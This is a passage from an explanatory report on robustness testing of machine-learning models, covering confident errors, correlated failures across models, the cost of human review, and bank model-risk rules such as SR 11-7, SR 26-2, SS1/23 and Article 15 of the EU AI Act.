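A confident mistake is more dangerous than a hesitant one because people are less likely to check it. If a clinic sends a doctor only the scans that the model labels with less than 90% confidence, the doctor can catch a wrong label given with 60% confidence but won't see one given with 99%. Perturbations can produce confident mistakes. In the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, so at least three-quarters of them would have passed a 90% threshold. Testers should therefore report how many failures get past whatever check will be used with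 the model.

A failure does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose a faulty credit model approves 100 bad loans a month, each of which will lose 10,000 euros, and borrowers take a year to default. The bank will have made loans that will lose 12 million euros before it sees the first default. The Federal Reserve and OCC warn of this problem in SR 11-7, and add that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A model that underestimates risk brings in new business at first, so the people best placed to notice the fault have little reason to look for it.

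Wrong decisions also differ in how easily they can be reversed, if at all. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can approve it a week later, but it can't recover money that a bankrupt borrower has spent. For an AI agent, a tester can record whether each wrong action was reversible, since a deleted draft and a completed payment would otherwise both count as one failure.

### Many copies of a model failing together

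Suppose a bank uses model B for 10,000 decisions a year. It should expect 10 failures, costing 500,000 in total. If the failures are independent, the worst 1% of years average about 19 failures and a cost just under 1 million. Suppose instead that the model fails only when a shared data feed breaks, which has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and makes all 10,000 decisions wrong. The expected cost is still 500,000 a year, but a year when the feed breaks costs 500 million, and the expected shortfall for the worst 1% of years rises to 50 million.

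The same thing can happen across companies that use the same model, or different models with the same weaknesses. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the public leaderboard Helm. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more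 often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after allowing for shared companies and architectures. The models are now old, but this pattern gives no reason to expect newer ones to fail more independently.

Random choice is too low a baseline for how often models give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, such as whether it accounts for hard questions. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent across all questions, both are wrong on 4% of them. Now suppose that half the questions are easy and both models always get those right, while each gets 60% of the hard ones right. Even if their errors on the hard questions are independent, both models are wrong on 8% of all questions. The choice of baseline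 matters for explaining the agreement and for deciding whether a different supplier would help, but it doesn't change the harm done when both models fail at once.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the difference between a predicted probability and an outcome of 0 or 1, so two forecasters who both knew the true probabilities would have identical errors. A high correlation is therefore not in itself a sign of a shared fault.

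Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings were random, only $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, would get none. If every firm ranked applicants perfectly, all would interview the same quarter and the other 75% would get no interviews. So the 20% measures how much the models agree rather than how many good applicants they wrongly exclude.

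Shared errors can also hide failures from the tester. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade the answers of others, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models. Several of the language-model tests described earlier also use a language model as the grader.

A tester can measure correlated failure directly by running the same perturbed inputs through every model and counting the joint failures. If a main model and its backup each fail on 1% of inputs and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of inputs, so the backup prevents 99% of the main model's failures. If the failures coincide, both fail on 1% of inputs and the backup prevents none.

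### Turning results into decisions

In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC list four responses to a model that proves inaccurate or unstable in some circumstances: change the model, rely on it less, limit its use, or develop a new approach. They add that a bank should reject a model if its faults are too severe to fix.

The choice depends largely on which cases fail. Suppose 80% of model B's failures come from 1% of its cases, perhaps borrowers close to a threshold that a perturbation test has found. Suppose also that a human review costs 20 per case and catches every failure.

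| Policy for model B | Cost of review per case | Cost of remaining failures per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Review every case | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Review the risky 1% | 0.2 | 10 | 10.2 |

Reviewing the risky 1% is the cheapest policy here. If reviewers caught only half the failures they saw, the total cost of that policy would rise to 30.2, and the total for reviewing everything would be 45. For model A, whose expected cost is 2 per case, reviewing everything would cost ten times as much as it saved.

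The model can also abstain, returning no answer when the expected harm from acting outweighs the burden of asking someone. This works only if the model or the tester can recognise the dangerous inputs. When failures have no visible pattern, the remaining choices are to reject the model or to retrain and retest it.

The Federal Reserve and OCC recommend tracking how often experts override a model. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, suggest that the model needs revision.

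In an experiment on simulated credit data, a perturbation test led Shen and colleagues to suggest one-level trees over slightly more accurate two-level ones. They were choosing between models in a study, so no bank's money was at stake. Their accuracy measure, AUC, ignores the size of each loan, so a lender would still need to check whether the simpler model made fewer expensive mistakes.

### What the rules require

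In the United States, SR 11-7 described something close to a perturbation test. It advised banks to use sensitivity analysis "where appropriate", before and after a model went into use. Banks were to make small changes to inputs and parameters and check that the outputs stayed within an expected range, since an unexpectedly large change could indicate instability. The guidance also called for varying several inputs at once to find interactions, and trying extreme values to find the limits within which the model works. Management needed a clear plan for using the results.

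On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2. It is mainly for banks with assets above 30 billion dollars. It does not use the term "sensitivity analysis". It gives examples of tests, such as trying a model on data from a later period or comparing alternative assumptions, but leaves the choice to the bank.

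SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but it covers other AI models, such as a neural network that scores borrowers. Banks must decide for themselves how to control the excluded systems. The agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

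The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024 for banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The principles apply to models built with any technology. The authority, which is part of the Bank of England, expects developers to use sensitivity analysis to find the boundaries within which a model performs acceptably. Independent reviewers should examine that evidence, and the bank should repeat the tests while the model is in use. If the tests reveal serious faults, the bank should consider strict controls or a ban on using the model for particular purposes.

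The EU's AI Act is law rather than guidance, but it is vaguer about tests. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to declare the level of robustness. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers should address where appropriate, but prescribes no test or threshold.

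*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act covers accidental disturbances under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. On that reading, testing with random noise and searching for adversarial examples serve different legal duties. Technical standards are supposed to supply the details. The Commission had asked for the standards by 30 April 2025, but Nolte and colleagues expected them to take a few years.

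An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 also delayed the duties. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

| Rule | Applies | Sensitivity analysis | Status |
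|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US) | April 2011 to April 2026 | Recommended where appropriate | Guidance, now withdrawn |
| SR 26-2 (US) | Since 17 April 2026 | Not mentioned | Guidance without enforceable standards |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Since 17 May 2024 | Expected during development, review and use | Supervisory expectation |
| Article 15 (EU) | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Not mentioned | Law |

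### Prescribed tests or discretion

The main argument for prescribed tests is that a bank or developer that chooses its own test can pick a lenient one. The developer of the laptop robot's screw detector, for example, could truthfully report the results of random search and leave out the far more frequent failures that PROBE found. A vague requirement to test has the same weakness. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, includes a yes-or-no item on whether robustness test reports exist, which even a very weak test would satisfy. Common tests would also let a supervisor compare models and would force the least careful firms to improve.

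The argument for discretion is that the right perturbation depends on the use, and a regulator can prescribe the wrong one. The NCUA, the US credit union regulator, tells credit unions in *Sensitivity Analysis* to change only one assumption at a time when they test models of interest-rate risk. This makes it easy to see which assumption matters, but misses failures that occur only when two assumptions change together, which SR 11-7 told banks to look for. A fixed test also becomes a target, and Mintun and colleagues showed that training on corruptions similar to a benchmark's can inflate a model's score.

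Industry seems to favour discretion. Breeden and Woods of the Bank of England wrote to the UK's Chancellor that most participants in the Bank's AI roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules. Their preference does not show whether discretion makes models safer.

A regulator can partly reconcile the two arguments by standardising the report but not the perturbations. It could let each bank choose perturbations that suit its business, but require it to state the perturbation families, the budget, the number of runs, the worst result and the estimated cost, so that a lenient test would at least be visible.

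The strongest reason for a common test is to detect correlated failures. Under SR 26-2, each bank should consider assumptions and data that its own models share, but it can't see whether its competitors' models fail on the same borrowers as its own. A supervisor could find out by running one confidential set of perturbed inputs through every bank's models.
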